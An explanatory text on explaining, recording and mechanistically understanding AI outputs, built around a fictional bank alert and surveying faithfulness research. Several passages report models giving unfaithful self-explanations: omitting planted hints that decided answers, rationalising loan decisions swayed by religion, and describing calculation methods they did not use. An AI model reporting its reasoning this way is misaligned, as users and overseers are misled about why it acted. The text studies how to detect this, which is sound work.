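# Explanation, provenance and mechanistic understanding of AI-generated outputs

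## Three questions about one AI output

Large language models are neural networks that generate text. Organisations use them to summarise files, score applications and recommend decisions. An output is the text, score or recommendation that an AI system returns for one input, and a person who acts on an output may later have to account for it. There are three kinds of account: an explanation of why the system returned the output, its provenance (the steps and people that produced it), and a mechanistic understanding of the computation inside the model. Each draws on different evidence, and a person can have any one without the other two.

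### A bank alert

The following case is fictional. A bank's monitoring system raises an alert on the account of a garden-furniture wholesaler. Nine transfers of €9,400 each have arrived within twelve days, and a rule in the system looks for repeated payments just under €10,000. People who want to hide a large sum sometimes split it this way, although ordinary trade can produce the same pattern. The bank's software gathers the customer's profile, fourteen months of transactions and the notes on an earlier alert. It passes them to a language model with an instruction to summarise the file and to recommend either closing the alert or escalating it to an investigator. The model returns six sentences:

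> The alert concerns nine incoming transfers totalling €84,600 between 3 and 14 March. The customer, a garden-furniture wholesaler, has held the account since 2017. Incoming payments also rose in March of last year. All nine senders are retailers that have paid the customer before. The bank closed an earlier alert on this account without filing a report. The pattern fits seasonal trade, so I recommend closing the alert.

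A compliance officer, who is responsible for how the bank handles suspicious transactions, must approve or reject this recommendation. She has the six sentences in front of her and can open the file if she has time. The sentences give the total but omit the individual transfer sizes that triggered the alert. A year later, an auditor or a supervisor may ask her to defend her decision.

### Why, how, and what happened inside

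Suppose the officer asks why the model recommended closing the alert. She wants an explanation, meaning an account, meant for a person, of why the system gave this output rather than another. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) similarly describes a scientific explanation as an answer to a "why" question that helps the listener understand what happened. The officer wants to know why the model recommended "close" and not "escalate", so a list of everything that had some influence would serve her badly. *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI* (Yao, 2021) draws on psychological research to argue that people prefer causes presented as a contrast and expect a selection of causes instead of the full set. A usable explanation might be that last March's rise in payments tipped the recommendation, and that without it the model would have recommended escalation. A customer whose account the bank had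 frozen would want a different contrast, such as why the bank froze their account and not their competitor's.

An auditor usually asks first how the six sentences came about. The answer is their provenance, the recorded history of the data, model, settings, steps and people that produced an output. Here that would include the transaction file as it stood that morning, the model's version, the exact instruction and the officer's approval. The approval belongs to the history even though nothing inside the model corresponds to it. Yao, following Kieron O'Hara, distinguishes what administrators do with an output from the mechanism that generated it. Provenance also depends on somebody having kept a run record, the stored log of a single run that produced an output. If the bank failed to log the model's version in March, the auditor cannot determine it from the text a year later. Investigators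 of AI failures need such records too. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, a trade-press report, describes plans by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to examine how monitoring and logging should change for AI systems. That work could extend NIST's log-management guidance to provenance and forensic evidence.

Researchers and developers ask what happened inside the model. Mechanistic understanding is knowledge, tested by intervention, of the internal computation by which a model produces an output. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes the field that seeks this knowledge as a search for components whose activations cause a specific behaviour. Activations are the numbers a model computes internally while it processes an input. A researcher might notice that certain activations are high whenever a file mentions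 seasonal trade, but this is only a correlation. If she suppresses those activations while the model processes the wholesaler's file, and the recommendation changes to "escalate", she has evidence that they contributed to the original recommendation. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) defines the field to include only explanations that identify causal processes and that evidence could refute.

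The three questions correspond only loosely to the people who ask them. Yao adopts a list of five groups with different aims: users want usability and trust, developers want verification and performance, affected people want fairness, deployers want acceptance and legal compliance, and regulators want trustworthiness and accountability. The compliance officer belongs to at least two of these groups because she uses the summary and represents the bank that deployed the model. In March she mostly needs an explanation, but when the auditor calls she also needs provenance.

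An explanation, a complete history and a map of the computation can all be accurate while the recommendation is wrong. An output's justification is the grounds on which it is correct or warranted, whatever process produced it. Invoices showing that the nine payments were for garden furniture would help justify closing the alert, even if the model had arrived at "close" by accident.

### How a language model produces text

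A language model works on tokens, which are words, word fragments and special characters (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*). Software splits the prompt (the instruction and the file) into tokens, and the network performs a long series of arithmetic operations on them using the model's weights. The weights are numbers set during training, and they normally stay the same from one file to the next. A model typically has billions of them (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025, *Explainability of Large Language Models*). The intermediate results, called activations, differ with every input and are lost after the run unless somebody saves them.

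One pass through the network ends in a list of probabilities, one for each token that could come next:

p(next token | all tokens so far)

A separate step, sampling, picks one token from this list and adds it to the text. The network then runs again on the longer text. Suppose that after "the recommendation is to" the network assigns 0.82 to "close", 0.15 to "escalate" and 0.03 to everything else. If the software always takes the most probable token, the answer is "close". If it draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, about 15 runs in 100 will continue with "escalate", even though the file and the preceding words are the same. For this reason, *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) warns against treating a single run as definitive evidence about whether an explanation is true of the model.

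The split between network and sampling also limits what mechanistic understanding can explain. Ayonrinde and Jaburi confine the field to explaining why the network, taken in isolation, produces the probabilities it does. A perfect explanation of that kind would account for the 0.82 but not for why one particular run drew "escalate". To explain that, the auditor needs the sampling settings and the random numbers the software used, which belong to provenance.

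Each token the model generates becomes part of the input for the next one, so the model computed its recommendation from its own first five sentences as well as from the bank's file. If the third sentence had been different, the recommendation in the sixth might have been different too.

Many current models also generate a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, before they answer. The model produces this step-by-step text token by token, like any other text. Later tokens depend on the trace, so it can affect the answer, but it may not contain everything that matters. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, routinely performs several intermediate steps in a single pass without writing any of them out. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, therefore treat the trace as another output to examine rather than as ground truth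 about the computation. Some products show the user only a reasoning summary, a shortened version of the trace. The six sentences in the bank are a source summary, which condenses documents or case data. The term "AI summary" can refer to either kind.

Retrieval adds text from documents that the user did not supply. Before the model runs, a search program looks through a collection, such as the bank's internal guidance on seasonal businesses, and copies the highest-ranked passages into the prompt. The added text leaves the model's weights unchanged, but it changes the activations and may change the recommendation. The officer cannot tell from the six sentences alone which passages the search returned or missed.

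### Plausible and faithful

If the officer asks the model for its reasons, it will generate some. A reason that a model writes for its own output is called a self-explanation, and it comes from the same token-by-token process as the summary. Herrewijnen and colleagues, citing an argument by Sarkar, hold that the model has no access to information about how it reached its prediction, so genuine introspection is unlikely. That claim may be too strong, since Lindsey and colleagues report signs of primitive circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku that track the extent of the model's own knowledge. But a signal that some fact is missing is far from an explanation of why the model recommended closing an alert.

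An explanation is plausible if it convinces a reader, whether or not it is true of the model, and faithful if it reflects what drove the output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, drew this distinction in nearly the same terms and complained that many authors blur it. They also argued that faithfulness is a matter of degree. Any explanation is an approximation that loses information, so it will always differ from the model on some inputs. Practitioners therefore need to know whether an explanation is faithful enough for their purpose.

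Arcuschin and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, decide on pairs of synthetic loan applications. The applications in one pair differed only in one sentence about the applicant's religious affiliation. The model rejected one and approved the other. Its reasoning did not mention religion as a factor in either case. It treated the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern in the rejection and as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness in the approval. A loan officer reading either text alone would find a sensible reason, but the ratio cannot explain why the decisions differed, because it was the same in both applications.

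One pair proves little, since two runs of a model can disagree by chance. The pair also combined a Hispanic-coded name with a Hindu affiliation, and the model may have reacted partly to the unusual combination. Stronger evidence comes from a comparison across 2,500 applications, in which the model approved applicants with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often, a difference so large that it is unlikely to be due to chance. Where the decision flipped, only 12.4% of responses cited religion in their reasoning. Religion therefore changed some decisions, mostly without being mentioned in the stated reasons, but the great majority of applicants would have received the same answer either way.

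This method is a counterfactual test, in which an investigator changes one part of the input or the computation and observes whether the output changes. Reading the explanation carefully cannot replace this test. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement of an explanation measures only plausibility, because a person who could tell whether it matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Expertise does help people detect flawed reasoning. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that a doctor may spot it behind technical language that impresses a layperson. The compliance officer would likewise notice an absurd claim about the garden-furniture trade, but she would have no reason to suspect a sound argument that played no part in the recommendation.

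A faithful explanation can also show that a recommendation is unfounded. If the model recommended closing the alert because it processed each €9,400 transfer as €940, a faithful explanation would describe that error and leave the officer no reason to rely on the recommendation. That would help the officer more than a fluent paragraph about seasonal demand.

Herrewijnen and colleagues propose that people treat self-explanations as arguments to evaluate, instead of as reports on the model's reasoning. This partly helps the officer. She can check in the file whether all nine senders had paid the customer before, and if they had, she has some justification for closing the alert. But she has learnt nothing about why the model recommended closing it, and therefore little about what it will recommend on the next file. Herrewijnen and colleagues also hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful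 explanation, and they call for self-explanations that are both faithful and useful for decisions.

### "Explainability" and "interpretability"

Much of the literature discusses these matters using the terms "explainability" and "interpretability", but authors disagree on what they mean. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, observes that some authors distinguish the two while others treat them as synonyms, often following the habits of their own discipline. Jacovi and Goldberg use them interchangeably. *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) found the same disagreement in 15 interviews. Seven interviewees accepted the terms as interchangeable, and ten tied interpretability specifically to understanding the model and its inner workings, so at least two held both views.

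Writers who distinguish interpretability from explainability may do so in opposite ways. In the traditional usage that Atakishiyev and colleagues report, interpretability is the extent to which a person can understand a model's workings directly, as with a small decision tree. When a model is too complex for that, explainability involves applying a secondary method to find out why it produced an output. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), an excerpt from the agency's risk management framework, nearly reverses this usage. There, explainability concerns "how" a system made a decision and refers to its underlying mechanisms, while interpretability concerns "why" and refers to what the output means to the user. Transparency concerns "what happened" and is the closest of the three to provenance. Broniatowski (2021), in *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability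 in Artificial Intelligence*, a report for NIST, illustrates the distinction between explanation and interpretation with a car's "check engine" light. The explanation is that the car's software detected irregular fuel flow, and the interpretation is that the driver should take the car to a mechanic.

In NIST's usage, work on a model's internal computation contributes to explainability, although the people who do it call it mechanistic interpretability. An answer to the officer's question "why close?" falls under interpretability, although she would surely call it an explanation. NIST is revising the framework, and the wording may change. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) notes that such distinctions matter when somebody must document evidence or when a regulatory reviewer asks what a claim about a model means. They can also matter in a bank's contracts.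 If a supplier promises "interpretable" summaries, it might mean that officers will understand them or that engineers can inspect the network behind them, and the officer would need to ask which.

From here on, explanation, provenance and mechanistic understanding have the meanings given above. "Mechanistic interpretability" refers to a research field, and "explainability" and "interpretability" otherwise appear only where a law, a standard or an author uses them.

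## How an output is explained, and how explanations are tested

The officer can look for an explanation in several ways. Feature attribution divides a numerical score among the inputs, counterfactual explanation looks for a change to the input that would have changed the output, and self-explanation means asking the model for its reasons. Attributions and counterfactuals come from running the system many times on altered inputs, so they rest on observed behaviour. Self-explanations do not, and researchers have spent several years working out how to test them.

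### Feature attribution

Suppose the bank also runs a scoring model that returns the probability that an alert deserves an investigator's time, and that two features affect the score. Feature A is a series of payments just under €10,000, and feature B is that most of the money leaves the account within a day. The score is 0.10 with neither feature, 0.40 with A alone, 0.20 with B alone and 0.80 with both. Together the features raise the score by 0.70, and the officer wants to know how much each contributes.

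The answer depends on which feature one adds first. Adding A first takes the score from 0.10 to 0.40, so A contributes 0.30 and B then contributes 0.40. Adding B first gives B only 0.10 and leaves 0.60 for A. The Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised for sharing the proceeds of a joint enterprise, averages over every possible order. For a feature i, its share is:

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

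Here n is the number of features, v(S) is the score when only the features in the set S are present, and the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The second bracket is what i adds to S. The first is the fraction of all orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. With two features, that fraction is always one half:

A: ½ × (0.40 − 0.10) + ½ × (0.80 − 0.20) = 0.15 + 0.30 = 0.45

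B: ½ × (0.20 − 0.10) + ½ × (0.80 − 0.40) = 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.25

The two shares sum to the full rise of 0.70, and the formula guarantees this for any number of features. But each added feature doubles the number of scores required. Twenty features require 1,048,576 scores, so software usually estimates the shares from a sample. Atakishiyev and colleagues mention SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values, as one way to explain a specific output of a language model.

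The officer could easily misread the 0.45. It looks like the amount by which the score would fall without A, but removing A takes the score from 0.80 to 0.20, a fall of 0.60. A on its own adds 0.30 and B on its own adds 0.10. The remaining 0.30 appears only when both are present, and the formula gives half of it to each. The shares hide this interaction. A second scoring model with no interaction at all would produce exactly the same shares:

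| | Bank's model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| A alone | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| B alone | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Both | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Share of A | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Share of B | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The difference matters to the customer if every alert above 0.50 goes to an investigator. Had the money stayed in the account, the bank's model would have scored the alert at 0.40, and nobody would have investigated. The second model would have scored it at 0.55, and it would still have gone to an investigator. The officer can't learn this from the shares, or tell from them whether 0.80 was a sensible score. The shares also depend on what the software substitutes for a missing feature, such as the average customer's value.

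Attribution needs a single number for every combination of features, which a scoring model provides but a written paragraph does not. An analyst could use the probability of one decisive token, such as the 0.82 that the model gave to "close" in the earlier example. But the model computed that probability partly from its own preceding sentences. An attribution might therefore assign most of the 0.82 to the words "seasonal trade", which the model had just written, and the officer still wouldn't know why it wrote them. Repeating this for every token in six sentences would give her a hundred or so lists of shares and no obvious way to combine them. Deleting words from the bank's file also produces broken text, and the model's behavior on that text may reveal little about how it handled the original.

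### Counterfactual explanation

A counterfactual explanation names a change to the input that would have changed the output. An example for the bank's scoring model is "If the money had stayed in the account, we would not have investigated." To find one, an analyst picks the outcome to compare with, alters one feature at a time, reruns the model and keeps the smallest change that moves the score across the threshold. An output can have several counterfactual explanations. Removing A would also have kept this alert below 0.50, so both explanations are true but incomplete.

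The method also works on text if researchers run each version often enough to separate the effect of the edit from the randomness of sampling. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) automates the procedure. The software samples 30 responses to each of tens of thousands of prompts, and a language model flags behaviour that looks unexpected. An investigator agent then runs 5 to 15 experiments in which it edits the prompt, samples new responses and measures how often the behaviour still occurs. A separate judge scores how well the experiments support the resulting explanation.

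In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B had to describe a short piece of code containing a function with parameters named "max" and "min". In 26 of 30 responses, it misstated the range of numbers the function returns. When the investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b" without changing the arithmetic, the error appeared in 1 of 30. The original names, which suggested a range, had caused most of the errors. Another model turned a light comedy into a story of psychological decline because the prompt contained the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted", a cause few readers would have guessed from the output. With "I love being accepted" instead, the story stayed a comedy.

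Karvonen and colleagues state that these explanations describe only the model's behaviour, not its internal computation or the training data behind it. They do not assume the written explanations are true, since many probably miss important causes, and rely only on the measured outcome of each edit. An edit that changes several things at once is hard to interpret. Some outputs also change for no discernible reason. For example, a protagonist's name may change from Sarah to Anna after a trivial rewording.

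The altered input has to be realistic too. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) criticise tests that insert random words or let a language model invent the changes. One such method produced medically inconsistent cases when applied to records of breast cancer patients. A bank would face the same problem if it deleted the nine transfers from the wholesaler's file but left the month's total unchanged.

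For the March alert, an analyst could remove the previous spring's payments, correct the totals and run the file 30 times. If the model still recommended closing the alert as often as before, last year's rise in payments didn't determine the recommendation. A full investigation in Karvonen and colleagues' study cost about one to two dollars in computing, so cost is unlikely to deter a bank that has kept the original file and can still run the same model.

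### Self-explanations and planted hints

A self-explanation takes even less effort to get, because the officer only has to ask for it. To test one, an investigator needs to know something that influenced the answer, and the simplest way is to introduce that influence herself. In a planted-hint test, she asks a question, then asks it again with a cue that points to a particular answer. For the cases in which the answer changes to the suggested one, she checks whether the stated reasons include the cue. In the bank, the cue might be a note in the file that the branch manager wants the alert closed. If the recommendation changes from "escalate" to "close" and the model writes only about garden furniture, its explanation has left out what changed the outcome.

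The loan applications in the previous section followed the same logic, with an applicant's religion as the cue. In 2023, *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, by Turpin and colleagues, used planted cues and found that models' stated reasons sometimes systematically left out factors that had determined their answers. This finding has shaped the field since. As an example of the design, Karvonen and colleagues describe a multiple-choice question in which the cue is a suggested answer.

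In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) attached hints to multiple-choice questions to test reasoning models, which seemed likely to do better because they write out so much before they answer. The models failed to mention hints that had been critical to their answers, according to Li, Guo and colleagues' summary in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2026). DeepSeek-R1 is widely reported to acknowledge hints 39% of the time. Cornish and Rogers (2025) tested the same model in *Examining the Faithfulness of Deepseek R1's Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* and concluded that their results raise concerns about using its reasoning as an explanation.

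The 39% is less reliable than it looks. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, compared three ways of deciding whether a response acknowledges a hint: a search for set phrases, a search combined with a language model, and an independent language model as judge. Young concludes that such figures do not measure an objective property of the model. The methods could disagree, for example, about a trace that ends "this also agrees with the manager's view". A phrase search would count it because it contains the right words. A stricter judge might not, because the trace presents the manager's view as a coincidence when it was in fact the cause. The placement of the cue also matters, according to *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026).

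Zaman and Srivastava (2026), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that failing to mention a hint doesn't by itself establish that a trace is unfaithful, though they don't claim that all traces are faithful. A trace may leave out one cause and report others correctly. For example, the manager's note might have tipped a close decision in which seasonal trade also counted. But this defence is of limited help to the officer, because she asked why the model recommended closing the alert rather than escalating it. If the note made that difference, an explanation that omits it doesn't answer her question.

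Mayne and colleagues raise a separate problem with the hint test, which works only when a hint can change the model's answer. Hints sway newer models less often, so the test has less to measure, whether or not the explanations have improved. Evidence from cases without planted hints helps here. Arcuschin et al. (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, found models that made errors in their reasoning and then silently corrected them, and models that used clearly illogical shortcuts on hard mathematics problems. A reader who gets only a shortened trace can't run the hint test reliably, because the shortening may have removed the mention of the hint.

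### Testing the tests

Other tests alter the reasoning trace and check whether the answer changes. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) describes four that Lanham and colleagues proposed in 2023. "Early answering" cuts the trace short and has the model answer immediately. "Adding mistake" puts an error into one step and lets the model regenerate the rest. "Filler token" replaces the whole trace with meaningless symbols such as dots. If the answer stays the same in any of these three tests, the trace is counted as unfaithful, on the grounds that the answer did not depend on it. "Paraphrasing" rewords the start of the trace without changing its meaning, so a changed answer counts against the trace.

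The assumptions behind these rules can fail. If the evidence in the wholesaler's file overwhelmingly favours closing the alert, the model may recommend closing it with or without a trace, even though the trace lists the right factors. A capable model may also notice the inserted mistake and correct it. Bentham et al. (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, adjusted one such metric for models' habit of favouring certain answer options. The adjusted score tracked accuracy closely (R² = 0.74, where 1 is a perfect linear fit), which suggests that it partly measured how good the models were at the task.

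Testing a faithfulness metric requires explanations already known to be faithful or unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, produced them by changing what models treat as true. For the question "Is Paris the capital of France?", they make one version of a model treat Berlin as the capital and another treat London as the capital. Both versions answer "no", but the explanation "no, because Berlin is the capital" is faithful only to the first. A useful metric should give that explanation a higher score for the first version than for the second. A metric's diagnosticity is the share of such pairs it ranks correctly, and random guessing would rank about half of them correctly.

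Zaman and Srivastava tested seven metrics on two small models, using fact-checking, analogy, counting and multi-step reasoning tasks. The metrics included the four trace tests above and a test that inserts a random word into the input and checks whether it appears in the explanation. Another, CC-SHAP, compares how input words contributed to the answer and to the explanation. All seven often failed to beat the random baseline. Metrics that gave a graded score did better than those that gave only "faithful" or "unfaithful".

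This experiment also has weaknesses. In the main runs, the researchers altered the model's beliefs by adding text to the prompt rather than changing its weights, and they used synthetic explanations written to fit each edit, which are less messy than real self-explanations. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) groups this work with a 2026 framework by Gur-Arieh and colleagues that also constructs a ground truth, and cautions that labels made this way hold only for the tasks and interventions that produced them. A metric that fails on questions about capital cities could still work on loan decisions, but this would need to be checked.

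Expert labels provide another way to test methods for detecting unfaithful reasoning. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) contains reasoning traces that experts have marked as faithful or unfaithful, so researchers can check whether a detector catches individual cases. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) compared metrics with human labels and reports that metric-based detection fails where models are wrong, which is where a bank would most want it to work. However, people who label a trace cannot see the computation behind it. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* warns that human judgements of faithfulness may be unsound for that reason, much as Jacovi and Goldberg argued in 2020. On the nine hard tasks in *When Reading the Chain of Thought Falls Short*, human reviewers often did no better than chance.

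Metrics also give conflicting results. An earlier paper, *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, found this for attributions on tabular data. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) ranked models' self-explanations with two metrics and found that the rankings differed enough to change which explanations they selected. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) concludes that faithfulness is not a single objective and that improving one aspect can worsen another.

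Earlier claims about how faithful a model is therefore need rechecking if they rest on one of these scores, whether the results were reassuring or alarming. Planted-hint tests are somewhat more reliable, because the change in the answer is observed and only whether the hint was "mentioned" is open to dispute. In 2025 Zaman and Srivastava reported that tests that corrupt the trace often performed no better than chance, but a year later they recommended them as part of a broader set of tools. Using several weak tests together is defensible, but a single faithfulness score from a supplier gives the bank very little evidence about the product.

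### Predicting the answer to a changed input

Counterfactual simulatability measures whether an explanation lets a reader predict the model's answer to a changed input. It does not measure what happened inside the model. Suppose the officer reads that the model recommended closing the alert because all nine senders had paid the customer before. She should then expect a different recommendation for a file with nine unknown senders, and someone can run that file to check her prediction.

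A reader may predict well without any explanation, so the test needs a comparison. Mayne and colleagues gave a predictor model the original question, the answer and a changed question, and asked what the first model would answer. They then repeated the request with the first model's explanation added. Their measure, Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG), is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

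NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictions are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 80% with it, NSG is 0.10 / 0.30, or about 33%. An NSG of 0 means the explanation didn't help, and a negative value means it made predictions less accurate.

The researchers tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and members of the Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, on 7,000 pairs of questions. Most pairs came from real tables of data on subjects such as heart disease, income and bank marketing, and the two cases in a pair differed in at most two features. Explanations from every model helped, with an NSG between 11.0% and 36.5% and a rise in accuracy of between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points. The researchers reached the same conclusion when they used reasoning traces instead of the explanations addressed to users.

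Between 5% and 15% of explanations were "highly misleading", meaning that all five predictor models got the changed case wrong after reading them. For instance, GPT-5.2 faced a hypothetical dilemma in which staying on course would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. It stayed on course, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved, although anyone relying on that principle would have predicted that it would stay on course again.

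Some of the shortfall comes from random variation in the models' answers, which no explanation could remove. Mayne and colleagues estimated the highest NSG a perfect predictor could reach for two models. For Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, it was 77.8%, compared with a measured 35.6%, so random variation explains only part of the gap.

The test covered choices between two answers, which are more like "close" or "escalate" than a six-sentence summary. Its predictors were also language models, and a compliance officer may read an explanation differently. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) makes a similar comparison with human participants as well as models, and Mayne and colleagues describe its results as positive. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses the same two-stage design to compare self-written reasons with feature attributions put into words, so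 these otherwise dissimilar methods can be compared directly.

### Training models to describe their own computations

If models explain themselves badly by default, training might improve their explanations. Li and colleagues trained models on experimental results in three tasks, so that the answer in each training example did not depend on anyone's opinion of a good explanation.

The model had to describe what a pattern in the activations responds to, such as the names of cities. It also had to predict what would happen if researchers replaced some activations with those from another run. For example, they might insert activations from "Rome is the capital of" while a model completes "Paris is the capital of", and see whether the answer changes from France to Italy. In the last task, a planted-hint test, the model had to predict whether its answer to a multiple-choice question would change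 without the hint, and to what.

For the activation swaps and the hints, the researchers checked each prediction against the outcome of the actual experiment. They then compared a model that had learnt to explain itself with a different model that had learnt from the same data. The figures below are for Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B as the outsider, and give the percentage of predictions that were entirely correct:

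| Prediction about Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B, trained | Llama-3.1-8B, trained | Qwen3-8B, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of swapping activations | 64.0 | 54.1 | 5.0 |
| Effect of removing the hint | 83.4 | 58.1 | 8.9 |

The model explained itself better than the other model could explain it, but training made far more difference than whether a model was explaining itself. The untrained Qwen3-8B predicted a change in only 8.6% of the hint cases, although the researchers had chosen the cases so that about half would change.

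The description task had a looser standard of truth, because an automated procedure wrote the reference descriptions and a language model judged how closely each new description matched them. When Llama-3.1-8B was the model under study, its own trained copy scored 76.2 out of 100, Qwen3-8B scored 70.3, and a Llama model almost nine times as large scored at most 74.1. Two models closely related to Llama-3.1-8B did as well as its own copy, scoring 77.0 and 77.1. The advantage seems to come from having activations similar to those of the model under study, which a closely related model can also have.

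The term "self-explanation" also needs some qualification, because Li and colleagues kept the original model fixed and trained a copy to explain it. For the tasks involving activations, they extracted the relevant numbers and gave them to the explainer as input, which differs from a model examining its own internals unaided. A prediction about "Hint: A" is also unlike a bank officer's question about a customer.

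Karvonen and colleagues tested whether such training carries over to ordinary behaviour. They trained models to predict whether a given edit to the prompt would change their own response, using the edits from their automated investigations. Accuracy improved on new cases, including planted hints that the training had not covered. But a different model trained on the same data predicted just as well, so they found no evidence that a model has privileged access to itself. They also trained models to write open-ended explanations. These helped weak predictor models but misled strong ones, because they contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

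### Information or rationalisation

On one view, a self-explanation is a rationalisation, in which the model writes the sort of reason a person would give for the answer, whatever produced it. The omitted hints and the driving dilemma fit this view, and so does Claude 3.5 Haiku's description of a schoolbook method for adding 36 and 59 that it had not used. On the opposing view, self-explanations have some connection to the model's decisions, since otherwise the explanations from all 18 models in Mayne and colleagues' study shouldn't have improved predictions.

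Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one written by a model from another family that had given the same answer. Predictors did worse with the substitutes, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points of NSG depending on the family. The difference was consistent, and it held for Gemma 3, which writes no reasoning trace that could have given it an advantage. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have self-knowledge.

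The same figures suggest that a competent outsider who knew only the question and the answer could have guessed most of the useful information in a self-explanation. For the GPT-5 family, self-explanations achieved an NSG of 35.9%, and outsiders' explanations achieved 31.7%. In every family, the outsiders' explanations provided roughly nine-tenths of the benefit. A rationalisation can therefore be informative, because models often decide for ordinary reasons, and those reasons predict the next decision fairly well.

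Self-explanations are therefore least dependable when a model has decided on unusual grounds, which are the cases an auditor most needs to find. The average gain was 42.8% on diabetes records and only 6.0% on moral dilemmas. In the income data, changes to education and occupation, but not to sex, race or age, made misleading explanations more likely, so misleading explanations don't necessarily mean that models systematically hide prejudice. Mayne and colleagues suspect that models struggle to put complicated judgements into words.

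The stated reason is useful to the officer as a hypothesis. If the reason is "The pattern fits seasonal trade", she knows which part of the file to change before running it again, and that test can show that the reason is wrong. Li and colleagues are optimistic about self-explanation, but they also say that in high-stakes settings people must always check what a model reports about itself against more rigorous methods.

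## How the production of an output is recorded

To rerun the wholesaler's file with one detail changed, the bank needs the file, the instruction and the model exactly as they were on that March morning. An auditor needs the same things and a note of who approved the result. Both have to get all of this from the run record, so what they can find out depends on how it is designed.

### The PROV model

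*PROV-DM* (World Wide Web Consortium, 2013) is a general model for such records, with three basic types. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file, a car or an idea. An activity takes place over a period of time and acts on entities. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity, an entity or another agent's actions, and may be a person, an organisation or a running program. Relations between them have past-tense names because they describe what has happened. An activity "used" an entity, an entity "was generated by" an activity, and an activity "was associated with" an agent.

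A bank customer's account changes every day, so for the entity in the record to have "fixed aspects", it has to be the customer's file as it stood at a particular minute. W3C gives the example of a car driven from Boston to Cambridge. The car in Boston and the car in Cambridge may count as two entities, in which case the drive used the first and generated the second.

The record below describes the March alert in W3C's notation, with invented names and times. A hyphen marks an omitted optional detail.

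```
entity(bank:file-0316)
entity(bank:instruction)
entity(bank:guidance-passage)
entity(bank:model, [bank:version="2.3"])
entity(bank:summary)
entity(bank:decision, [bank:value="close"])

activity(bank:model-run, 2026-03-16T09:14:02, 2026-03-16T09:14:09)
activity(bank:review, 2026-03-16T10:31:00, 2026-03-16T10:33:00)

agent(bank:alert-software, [prov:type='prov:SoftwareAgent'])
agent(bank:officer, [prov:type='prov:Person'])

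used(bank:model-run, bank:file-0316, -)
used(bank:model-run, bank:instruction, -)
used(bank:model-run, bank:guidance-passage, -)
used(bank:model-run, bank:model, -)
wasGeneratedBy(bank:summary, bank:model-run, -)
wasAssociatedWith(bank:model-run, bank:alert-software, -)

used(bank:review, bank:summary, -)
wasGeneratedBy(bank:decision, bank:review, -)
wasAssociatedWith(bank:review, bank:officer, -)
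```

An auditor would notice that the review took two minutes and that no line connects it to the file. Either the officer approved the recommendation without opening the file, or the software doesn't log who opens files. The auditor has to find out which before drawing any conclusion.

The model run used a passage from the bank's guidance and generated the summary, but the passage may not have influenced the summary. PROV records influence with a separate relation, "was derived from". W3C illustrates the difference with a painter who mixes some paint but never applies it to the canvas. The painting session used the paint, but the painting doesn't derive from it. Derivation requires influence as well as use followed by generation, and PROV doesn't specify how to establish influence. Software that adds a derivation line for every document in the prompt therefore records influence without evidence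 for it.

### Prompts, tool calls and decisions

The record above represents everything between the file and the summary as one activity, which is too coarse for an AI agent, a system in which a model chooses steps and calls tools such as database searches. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends the W3C model to cover these steps. It adds subtypes of the existing types, so an ordinary PROV record and an agent's record can form one connected graph.

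| PROV type | What PROV-AGENT adds | Example in the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | AI agent | The alert assistant |
| Activity | Tool execution | A search for earlier payments from the nine senders |
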